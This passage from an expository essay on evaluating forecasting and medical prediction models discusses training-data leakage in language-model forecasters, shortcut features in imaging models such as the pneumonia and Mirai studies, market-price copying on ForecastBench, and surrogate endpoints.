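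Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency. A model whose training text ends in December 2025 has current information about governments, prices and wars when it forecasts January 2026, but its information is out of date when it forecasts the following autumn. This advantage is legitimate, since a forecaster is supposed to know the present, but it fades as the forecast date moves further past the cutoff, so it produces the same pattern as leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have raised the model's scores on them.

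More questions from before a model's cutoff can't show how much leakage improved its score. Suppose its average Brier loss on such questions is 0.15. If leakage can only help, its loss without leakage would have been between 0.15 and 1, the maximum Brier loss, so leakage lowered the loss by between 0 and 0.85. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, every value in that range is consistent with the same forecasts and outcomes. Adding questions would make the 0.15 more precise but wouldn't narrow the range.

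### How partial recall inflates a score

Zhang and Stadie treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture of the forecast the model would have made honestly and the outcome itself:

contaminated forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* is the share of the outcome that the model recalls, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The forecast's distance from the outcome shrinks by a factor of 1 − *w*. Because the Brier score squares that distance, the loss falls from *b*, the honest loss, to (1 − *w*)²*b*. The saving is

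*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b* × *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happens, so that *b* is 0.7², or 0.49.

| Share recalled (*w*) | Forecast | Brier loss | Share of the maximum saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

If a model's memory of the outcome moves its forecast halfway to the correct answer, its Brier score improves by three quarters as much as it would with full knowledge. For example, the model might raise its forecast from 0.30 to 0.65 for an event that did happen. A forecast of 0.65 still looks like ordinary uncertainty, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that the model had seen the answer.

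The saving also depends on how surprising the event was. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, *b* would be only 0.01, and even perfect recall could save no more than that. Leakage therefore helps most with events that surprised people at the time and were later covered well in the training text. These are also the events where evaluators most want to know whether a model has foresight.

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) each, including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. Both copies saw the same reports, except that the outcomes were removed for one copy, so both gained equally recent knowledge. Each question had between zero and 64 reports. On questions with no reports, the copies scored about the same. A single report improved the Brier score of the copy that saw outcomes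 by about 0.01, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063.

The formula predicted the gain well at most difficulty levels but overestimated it for the hardest fifth of questions, where the model recalled less. The formula also assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast towards the truth, but a mistaken early report could move it away.

### Measuring leakage at the cutoff or against a clean model

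An evaluator who knows a model's exact training cutoff can estimate leakage by comparing questions settled just before and just after that date. Without leakage, accuracy should change gradually from week to week, so a sudden rise in loss at the cutoff suggests the model remembered earlier outcomes. If the average Brier loss is 0.14 just before the cutoff and 0.19 just after, leakage lowered the loss by an estimated 0.05. The estimate is valid only if the stated cutoff is right and nothing else changes abruptly there, such as the kind of question or the length of the forecasts. It also applies only to questions settled close to the cutoff. Leakage may be greater for older events, because reports about an event take time to accumulate online.

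In the planted-leak experiment, this method measured a jump of 0.052 for the contaminated copy and 0.012 for the other copy. But the actual gain per question averaged only 0.024. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the contaminated copy learned to favor "no" in general, which made it worse on questions after the cutoff and so enlarged the jump. A jump shows that contamination changed the scores, but its size may not be the right amount to subtract.

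Another way to estimate leakage is to compare the suspect model with a similar model that has seen none of the outcomes, using the same questions. Suppose the suspect's Brier loss is 0.06 higher on questions resolved after its training cutoff than on those resolved before it, and the other model's loss is 0.04 higher. Differences in recency and difficulty account for 0.04, which leaves 0.02 for leakage. If the suspect's measured loss on the earlier questions was 0.15, its adjusted loss is 0.17. This method covers the whole period before the cutoff, not just the weeks around it, but it assumes that both models' losses would have changed by the same amount without leakage.

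That requirement is hard to meet. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they compared a Qwen3.5 model with GPT-5, which they had chosen in advance for its similar pattern of scores. The estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead. A weak model makes little use of recent knowledge, so its scores hardly change over time, and the estimate then counts the stronger model's benefit from recent knowledge as leakage.

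The two methods found little leakage in current models. Five models had looked contaminated by the usual check, but none showed significant leakage after the adjustment. In a separate test of four models, none had a significant jump at its own cutoff. The one positive result came from comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made in real time. The jump at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff was 0.078, with a margin of error from 0.057 to 0.124, but only 60 of the 399 questions fell on one side of the date. Comparing GPT-5.5 with models from other companies gave a jump of 0.034, which was not significant.

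The negative results are only limited evidence against contamination. The smallest effect that the comparisons with GPT-5 could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. Planting 64 reports per question had produced an effect of 0.063, so some of the comparisons could have missed contamination that heavy.

### Inflation forecasts, replayed and in real time

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares a backtest with forecasts of events that had not yet happened. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to forecast US inflation. For the backtest, they asked the same model in October 2025 to imagine that it was each date from January 2019 to April 2024 and to use no later information. OpenAI has given two knowledge cutoffs for this model,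 April 2023 and December 2023, and the researchers used April.

The study compared the model's estimate of each month's inflation with one from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which publishes daily estimates before the official figure is out.

| Months | Type of forecast | GPT-4 Turbo's mean squared error | Cleveland's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 | Replayed, before the cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 |
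| May 2023 to April 2024 | Replayed, after the cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | Real time | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was lowest in real time, but only because inflation had become steadier and easier to estimate. Compared with Cleveland, the model looked fairly competitive in the replayed months before its cutoff and poor in the other two periods. It got the direction of change wrong in 24% of months before the cutoff and 54% of months in real time. Its forecasts for the year ahead barely changed from month to month.

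One set of forecasts about past events is hard to explain unless the model had memorized the outcome. When asked to imagine that it was May 2021 and forecast inflation for May 2022, the model answered 8.6% in 17.5% of cases. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.53%.

Memory doesn't explain the whole decline. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access, so by May 2024 its information about the economy was months or even a year old, and its real-time forecasts would have been worse than earlier ones even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie call this the recency effect. Alam and colleagues gave the model the top ten results of a web search, which made its forecasts more variable but not necessarily more accurate. Their results show that the replayed scores were a bad guide to this model's real-time accuracy, but not how much of the difference came from leakage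 or how well a newer model with good search tools would do.

### Models whose training text stops at a date

A model whose training text ends at time zero has no memory of the outcome to remove. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, AI researcher Owain Evans calls such systems vintage models. He suggests training one on text up to 2019 and then giving it news of the covid-19 pandemic as it arrived, to see how well it predicts the next few months. Evans thinks some leakage is unavoidable even then, because what people preserve from the past depends on what they later came to care about.

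*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Talkie was the largest vintage model its developers knew of in April 2026. When asked whether there would be a second world war, it answered no, on the grounds that the "madness of 1914-1918" had passed, although it also warned of remaining tensions in Europe.

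Some text written after 1930 got into the training data of talkie, a language model meant to know nothing after that year. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the training text also contained information about the Second World War and the United Nations, despite a classifier designed to catch it. Later text can get in when a book from 1925 has a preface from 1960, or when a library catalogues a book under the wrong year. The developers also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers while they trained it to follow instructions, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour somewhat less true to its period.

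Developers can check whether a cutoff holds by measuring how much probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from different years. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. The probability talkie assigned to the descriptions fell for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar fall after the cutoff for TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas a modern model assigned about the same probability to events from all periods. These averages show that most later knowledge is absent, but they could easily miss a few leaked facts like the ones about Roosevelt, and a single leaked fact can be enough to answer a question.

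Training on old text made talkie less capable. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computing, and it did better than talkie on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 halved the gap. Errors in scanned pages may explain part of what remains. In one of the developers' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions.

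More recent cutoffs avoid the scanning problem. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens each, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler saved them, which is more reliable than the date a page displays. To teach the models to follow instructions, they had a modern model write questions and answers from each year's pages, and a script rejected any example with factual words that were not in the original page.

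Yan and colleagues then used the series to measure how much knowledge of the future inflates a backtest. The models rated about 61,000 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each headline was rated by a model whose training text ended before the headline's year, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated every headline, the difference was 0.330 percentage points. The models without knowledge of the future therefore had most of the predictive power, but a backtest with the 2024 model would have overstated it by about a sixth.

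Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger models of the same kind, with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and argue that removing future knowledge now reduces ability very little. Their results suggest a larger loss. On seven tests of common sense and language understanding, their best model averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model of about the same size. On one set of easy science questions, the scores were 54.4% and 81.8%. They attribute most of the gap to scale, and more training might well narrow it, but nobody has shown that for a model anywhere near the size of today's best.

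None of these models can stand in for a frontier model. Eliseev and Seleznev describe the existing date-limited models as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones, and Yan and colleagues say they did not build theirs as a replacement. A much more capable model might have predicted a recession that DatedGPT missed. If DatedGPT does predict the recession, that is some evidence that the information needed was available at the time, but it doesn't show that the larger model used that information rather than remembering the outcome.

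Date-limited models are more useful as a reference for judging a larger model's memory. In the study of American growth, Arunkumar and colleagues compared seven modern models with date-limited models whose training text always ended before the quarter in question. Six of the seven were significantly better at identifying the strong quarters from the date alone, which is good evidence that they had seen the outcomes. The researchers then tested whether this memory improved forecasts of growth from central bank documents. It changed the error by only a few per cent, but 50 quarters of data were too few to reliably detect an improvement smaller than about 9%. Comparing forecast errors can therefore fail to reveal that a model remembers the outcomes, even when its memory of them is clear.

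A developer could make a date-limited version of a frontier model, but Evans estimates that training a state-of-the-art model may cost more than $200 million and take 50 trillion words. To reduce the extra cost, Evans suggests training on text in date order and saving a copy of the model when the text reaches, for example, the end of 2021, before continuing with later text. Evaluators could then backtest the saved copy on events from 2022 onwards. This copy would be much closer to the finished model than DatedGPT is, although it would have trained on less text. Its developers would also still have to teach it to follow instructions using only examples from before 2022.

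## Testing whether the prediction rests on a shortcut

A model free of leakage may still rely on a shortcut feature, such as the look of images from one CT scanner. If a hospital sends patients with a worrying history to that scanner, a prospective cohort there wouldn't expose the problem, because the same kind of patient would keep going to the same scanner and the sealed forecasts would stay accurate. The model would fail only when the hospital rearranged its scanners or a hospital that assigns patients to scanners differently adopted it.

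Doctors' decisions leave many such signals in medical records. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well the results of 272 common laboratory tests and the timing of the orders predicted three-year survival. It used the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. Timing was the better predictor for 68% of the tests associated with mortality, according to the summary in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably already worried. A model that uses the timing may forecast correctly for years, but it would get worse if the hospital moved all blood tests to a fixed morning round.

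Such signals are hard to remove. The model in the 2026 paper *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses 39 laboratory measurements that doctors rarely order all at once, so a separate model first fills in the missing values. The researchers acknowledge that the prediction model still has partial access to the pattern of what doctors measured, and they ran control analyses to quantify its contribution.

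### A baseline given only the suspect variables

The easiest test is to predict the outcome from the suspect variables alone and see how close that comes to the model's score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On new patients from both places, its AUC was 0.931. But 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. A baseline that used no images and gave every patient their hospital's average rate had an AUC of 0.861.

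The network could easily have learned to do the same. When the researchers trained another network to name the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals, partly because the metal tokens that technicians used to mark the patient's left or right side differed between them.

The AUC is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, so splitting the pairs by hospital shows what the network added. The published rates imply that about 92% of the test patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. In 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of pairs, the patient with pneumonia was therefore at Mount Sinai and the other at the NIH, and the baseline ranks all of these correctly. In 0.08 × 0.20 = 2% the hospitals are the other way round, and it gets them all wrong. In the other 25%, both patients come from the same hospital and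 the baseline can only guess. Its AUC is

0.736 + 0.248/2 = 0.86

The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Excluding same-hospital pairs of positive and negative cases from the overall AUC gives the network's performance on pairs from different hospitals.

| Pairs compared | Share of pairs (rounded) | Hospital-only baseline | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| From different hospitals | 75% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
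| Both from Mount Sinai | 18% | 0.50 | 0.805 |
| Both from the NIH | 6% | 0.50 | 0.733 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The network beat the baseline only on pairs from the same hospital, which are the comparisons a doctor there needs. The hospital alone could account for 0.36 of the 0.43 by which the network beat guessing.

A baseline can test only the variables that somebody thought of. Zech and colleagues discovered late, by looking through the images, that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of portable scanner from the wards and stored its images with black and white reversed. A network could tell emergency department images from ward images every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). But few of the X-rays came from the emergency department, so even perfect identification of the department would do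 little to help predict pneumonia. Their figures imply that a baseline using only the department would have an AUC of about 0.51.

A model may match a strong baseline without using the same information. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* describes a model that predicts hip fractures from Swedish national registers, without a patient examination. Its AUC was 0.89 at one year and 0.85 at five. A new model that reached 0.85 from a bone scan might be detecting the same differences in age and illness, or something else. To find out, evaluators can add the scan model's score to the register data and check whether the combined forecast is better than the one from the register data alone.

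In forecasting, the equivalent baseline is given only the wording of the question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions that another model had written from news reports, and tested it on later ones. DeBERTa was given no articles, and the answers were balanced so that always saying yes would score 50%. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. On four-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%, it scored up to 80%, and it still scored 55% after the questions were rewritten with a newer model and better prompts.

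Those questions leaked information about the outcome, because their wording came from reports of it. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where people write the questions in advance, DeBERTa got 55% and 59%. That smaller advantage comes from a shortcut rather than a leak, and it could persist in a live test.

### Whole hospitals or periods held out

Evaluators can also test a model on hospitals that supplied none of its training data. On X-rays from Indiana University's network, the pneumonia model's AUC was 0.815. That looks like a steep fall from 0.931, but it is about what the network achieved within Mount Sinai, and the difference between the two training hospitals had inflated the higher figure. (Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the margin of error ran from 0.745 to 0.885.)

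Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

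Early in the covid-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of covid patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so a network could use almost any difference between the sources as a shortcut to predict the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way on 408 covid X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. When tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers had hoped to prevent this by training on the Spanish images, where both groups came from one region, but those networks also did well on their own data and poorly on the first set.

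A later period at the same hospital can serve as the held-out setting. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a covid model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose collection ended eleven months later. The two collection periods overlapped, so the change of period may not explain the drop. Scores can also drop because a new hospital defines the disease differently or has harder cases.

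Testing a model on outside data misses shortcuts that also work in that data. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would do well at any hospital whose X-rays include treated patients, but miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their data sets. A covid model that exploited either could keep some of its accuracy on outside data without detecting any disease, so they consider outside testing insufficient on its own.

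### Altered inputs

If a model depends on a signal, changing it should change the model's forecast. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between X-rays of patients with and without covid. The marker style common in covid images raised the predicted odds of covid, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the markers themselves mattered. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they typically appeared in images from the covid source, also raised the odds.

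Evaluators can test whether a language model relies on a shortcut by rewording a question without changing its meaning. If the forecast moves from 30% to 60% because "will the company launch" became "will the launch take place", it depends at least partly on the wording.

Removing everything except the supposed signal is harder. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a covid model by Bassi and Attux that first erases everything outside the lungs from the X-ray. Maps of the regions that influenced its output agreed with those radiologists considered important, but Bassi and Attux still found bias from the choice of database. The lungs in two sets of images can differ in sharpness or contrast as well as in disease. An altered image may also look so unlike real ones that the model's response to it means little.

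### Does Mirai forecast a cancer or find one?

Tests with altered mammograms have raised the question of whether Mirai, the MIT breast cancer model, relies on a shortcut. Omoleye and colleagues tested Mirai on an ethnically diverse group of women, and AuntMinnie's *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer* reports AUCs of 0.71 at one year and 0.65 at five. Mirai performed worse at every horizon when it had only images of the unaffected breast, and the researchers concluded that the model probably depends on early changes in the breast where the cancer later appears.

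But leaving out the affected breast removes every difference between the left and right breasts, as well as any early tumour. *AsymMirai* (2024) shows that Mirai relies on such differences. When the researchers mirrored the images so that the two sides matched, Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even for women whose images showed lesions that needed attention. So a drop in performance without the affected breast doesn't show whether a model finds small tumours or recognises an asymmetry associated with cancers years away. The researchers also built a simpler model that only compares the two sides. RSNA's *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer* reports that it did almost as well as Mirai over one to five years, on 210,067 mammograms.

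The timing of the cancers is more informative. According to AuntMinnie's *Mirai outperforms Tyrer-Cuzick in breast cancer prediction*, Mirai identified 23.6% of the women who developed cancer after a negative mammogram, but 36.3% when the cancer appeared within six months. Many of those tumours must already have been present at the time of the mammogram. In the test by Omoleye and colleagues, Mirai was no better over one year than radiologists' ratings of how suspicious the mammograms looked (an AUC of 0.68 against 0.73, a difference that could be chance). It was clearly better for cancers two to five years later, at 0.63 against 0.54. Mirai probably both detects existing tumours and predicts future ones, although a slow-growing tumour could be present, and faintly visible, for several years.

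Whether this matters depends on the decision. A clinic choosing whom to invite for an MRI scan loses nothing if a high score means that a tumour is already there. A woman considering five years of a preventive drug needs to know her risk of cancers that haven't formed yet. If her score came from a suspicious spot that an MRI then showed to be harmless, she may have little reason to take the drug. The model's past accuracy also might not last. If better software helps radiologists catch more small tumours at screening, fewer will remain in the mammograms they call negative, and Mirai's AUC on those mammograms could fall even if the model stays the same.

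### Outcomes the model should not be able to predict

Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on hip X-rays to predict 19 facts other than whether the hip was fractured. The networks identified the scanner model perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, and could often tell whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). This shows that the images contain the information, but not that a network trained to detect fractures uses it.

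To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, evaluators have to examine the finished model's scores. For a lung cancer model, they could take people who stayed free of the disease for six years and check whether the model gave higher risks to those scanned on one machine. They could also check whether its scores predict broken wrists. Developers of a language model could add questions about fair lottery draws to its forecasting test, written by the same method as the other questions. If the model beats chance on the lottery questions, the questions or the search results reveal the answers.

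A positive result doesn't prove that the prediction rests on a shortcut. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, so a good lung cancer score will predict heart attacks too. People scanned on one machine may really be at higher risk, so it is fairer to compare only people of similar age and smoking history. A negative result rules out only the shortcuts that would have affected the chosen outcome.

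### Matched comparisons

In a matched comparison, evaluators choose cases and controls who are alike in the suspect variables, so those variables can no longer help the model predict the outcome. Badgeley and colleagues used 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, from 9,024 patients. Their network had an AUC of 0.78, but a model given only hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, reached 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve on that. They then compared the test X-rays that showed fractures with increasingly similar ones that did not.

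| Controls matched on | Network's AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random controls) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including recent falls and pain | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the network was no better than guessing (the margin of error for its AUC ran from 0.46 to 0.58). But hip X-rays do contain enough information to find fractures. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a model by Gale and colleagues, its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

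The first network would have misled doctors even at the hospital where it performed well. A doctor who knew that a patient was old and had just fallen would unknowingly count those facts twice, because the network's score already reflected them. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the network's output with a separate prediction from patient variables as if the two were independent. The combined prediction had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the patient variables together.

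Matching works only for recorded variables, and it can remove legitimate signal. If evaluators of a six-year fracture forecast matched patients on bone density, they would remove much of the information the forecast should use, and the resulting fall in AUC would not be evidence against the model.

Developers can match a question for a language model with a near copy that has the opposite answer. For example, they might ask about a city where a strike happened and a neighbouring city where one didn't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls this only a partial fix, because the questions can remain too specific.

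### Language models that copy the market

A model will usually forecast better if it uses the prediction market price available when the forecast is made. Using the price is a shortcut only if people take the model's score as evidence that it can forecast unaided. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from forecasting platforms and shows some models the price from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The model gave the exact price in 26 of 122 cases, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

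ForecastBench also runs the same models without showing them the price, which amounts to an altered-input test. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 30 such pairs of runs on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

A good score can't show whether a model's forecast adds any information to the market price. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) fits one statistical model to the price alone and another to the price plus the forecast, then measures how much more probability the second assigns to what happened. Across 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, the average gain from frontier models was about 0.001 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. That raises the probability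 of the actual outcome by about 0.1% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 50.05%. Newer models did no better than older ones.

For superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, the gain was about 0.09 nats, or 9%. That figure comes from 23 people in one round in July 2024. Their advantage over the models on the 56 questions they answered had a margin of error from 0.004 to 0.177 nats, so its size is very uncertain. Some of the human gain may come from correcting known biases in market prices. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems itself, but it used public data.

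The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that a system from Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. It warned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the margins of error overlapped. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently or aggregate market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast mentioned heavy reliance on market-based trackers.

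In August, Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompts. Without this correction for multiple tests, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast beat the market significantly. Dominus considers the uncorrected results fair for these two because others had singled them out beforehand. This reasoning is weak for Cassi's system, which had attracted attention by scoring highly on what were probably many of the same questions.

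A system can score worse than the market and still add information to it. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did slightly worse than market prices on its own, but averaging its forecasts with the prices beat the prices alone. Vaticinus Research also found a somewhat larger gain, 0.004 nats, for entries that used search and other tools, but the gain almost vanished when the best round was excluded. Perhaps doing research helps where a more capable model alone does not, but the evidence is still limited.

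Most of the 1,000 claims in the technology protocol would have no market price to copy. If a few do, evaluators can keep the prices out of the saved web pages and score those claims separately.

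## Judging the predictions before the outcomes arrive

The technology claims in the example protocol resolve at the end of 2031, and the last six-year scan results come in at the end of 2033. Hospitals and investors will want to decide sooner whether to rely on either model. In the meantime, evaluators can use an earlier measurement in place of the outcome, measure a model's accuracy on shorter-term forecasts, or check whether its forecasts are consistent with one another.

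### A surrogate that failed

In statistics, a surrogate is an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome. A surrogate for lung cancer within six years might be a growing nodule on a scan at year two, and one for a commercial solar panel might be a working pilot line.

Heart attack patients who have many extra, badly timed heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo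 (3.5%).

Irregular beats really do predict death, so a doctor could reasonably use them to judge which patients are in danger. To stand in for death in a trial of a treatment, they have to do more than that. The statistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), and textbooks usually list four:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
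3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition can be written as P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*), where *T* is the treatment, *S* is the surrogate and *Y* is the outcome. The drugs in CAST violated this condition because they suppressed the irregular beats but could also provoke a fatal heart rhythm. Counting irregular beats beforehand did not reveal that danger.

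Researchers can't check the fourth condition without the outcomes they were trying to avoid waiting for. In practice, they rely on surrogates that have correctly indicated whether similar treatments worked in the past. This track record is some reassurance when a new drug is of a familiar type, but very little when it is the first of its type.

### The surrogate index

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to combine many early measurements in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They start with an older data set that contains both the early measurements and the long-term outcome. From it they estimate the average outcome for people with each combination of early measurements *s* and characteristics *x* from before the treatment:

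*h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

They then calculate *h* for everybody in a new experiment, where only the early measurements exist so far, and compare the two groups:

estimated long-term effect = average *h* among the treated − average *h* among the untreated

Suppose older records show that people who have a job 18 months after joining a training programme work 70% of the time over nine years, and people who don't have one work 30%. If a new programme raises employment at 18 months from 40% to 50%, the estimated long-term effect is 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 4 percentage points.

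The estimate is right only if the programme affects later employment entirely through what the early measurements capture. The 4-point estimate would be too high if the programme got people into temporary jobs that ended in the third year, and too low if it also taught skills that didn't help them find work until the fifth. Adding more early measurements, such as wages, makes the assumption easier to satisfy because they capture more of the ways the programme could affect later employment. The relation between the early measurements and the outcome must also be the same in the old data as in the new experiment, and a recession could easily change it.

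Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. They used employment in the first year and a half to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual nine-year outcomes, because *h* averages over the luck that affects individual careers later. An index built from CAST's irregular beats could have been just as precise, but it would have wrongly predicted fewer deaths.

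### Scoring a forecast against a surrogate

Evaluators of a forecasting model may have no treatment to assess, only forecasts to score. If *h* is the chance of the event given the surrogate, the expected Brier cost of a forecast *f* is

*h*(1 − *h*) + (*f* − *h*)²

which is the earlier formula for the Brier score with *h* in place of the true probability. It needs an assumption like Prentice's fourth: among cases with the same surrogate, the forecast must carry no further information about the outcome.

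A better model can violate that assumption. Suppose 900 people have no growing nodule two years after their first scan, and older records suggest that 2% of such people will develop cancer by year six. A simple formula gives all of them a 2% risk. A new model gave 180 of them a 10% risk and the other 720 a 0% risk, and by year six all 18 cancers are among the 180.

| Forecast for the 900 people | Brier score estimated from the surrogate | Brier score at six years |
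|---|---|---|
| 2% for everybody | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 10% for 180 people, 0% for 720 | 0.0212 | 0.0180 |

At year two the new model looks worse than the formula, but at year six it is better. Scoring against nodules penalises the new model for detecting something the nodules don't show. It is therefore safer to use a surrogate to monitor a model whose long-term value other evidence already supports than to choose between an old model and a new one.

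### What ForecastBench has settled so far

A model's shorter forecasts can be scored against real outcomes, but it is unclear how well accuracy at one month predicts accuracy at five years.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) was built to follow forecasts over both short and long periods. It releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from forecasting platforms, and software generates the others from templates, using public data series such as share prices or the number of protests in Niger. Each generated question covers eight dates: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The human forecasters took part in mid-2024, so their one-year forecasts have settled, but their three-year forecasts will not settle until mid-2027 and their ten-year forecasts until 2034.

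ForecastBench also uses a surrogate. Until a question from a forecasting platform settles, the benchmark scores each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. This is the formula above with the crowd's forecast as *h*, minus a term that is the same for everyone. It works if the crowd already has all the information in the forecast. Suppose the right probability is 30% and the crowd stays at 10%. Before the question settles, the correct forecast gets a penalty of 0.04 and a copy of the crowd's forecast gets none. Once it settles, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the correct forecast and 0.25 for the copy.

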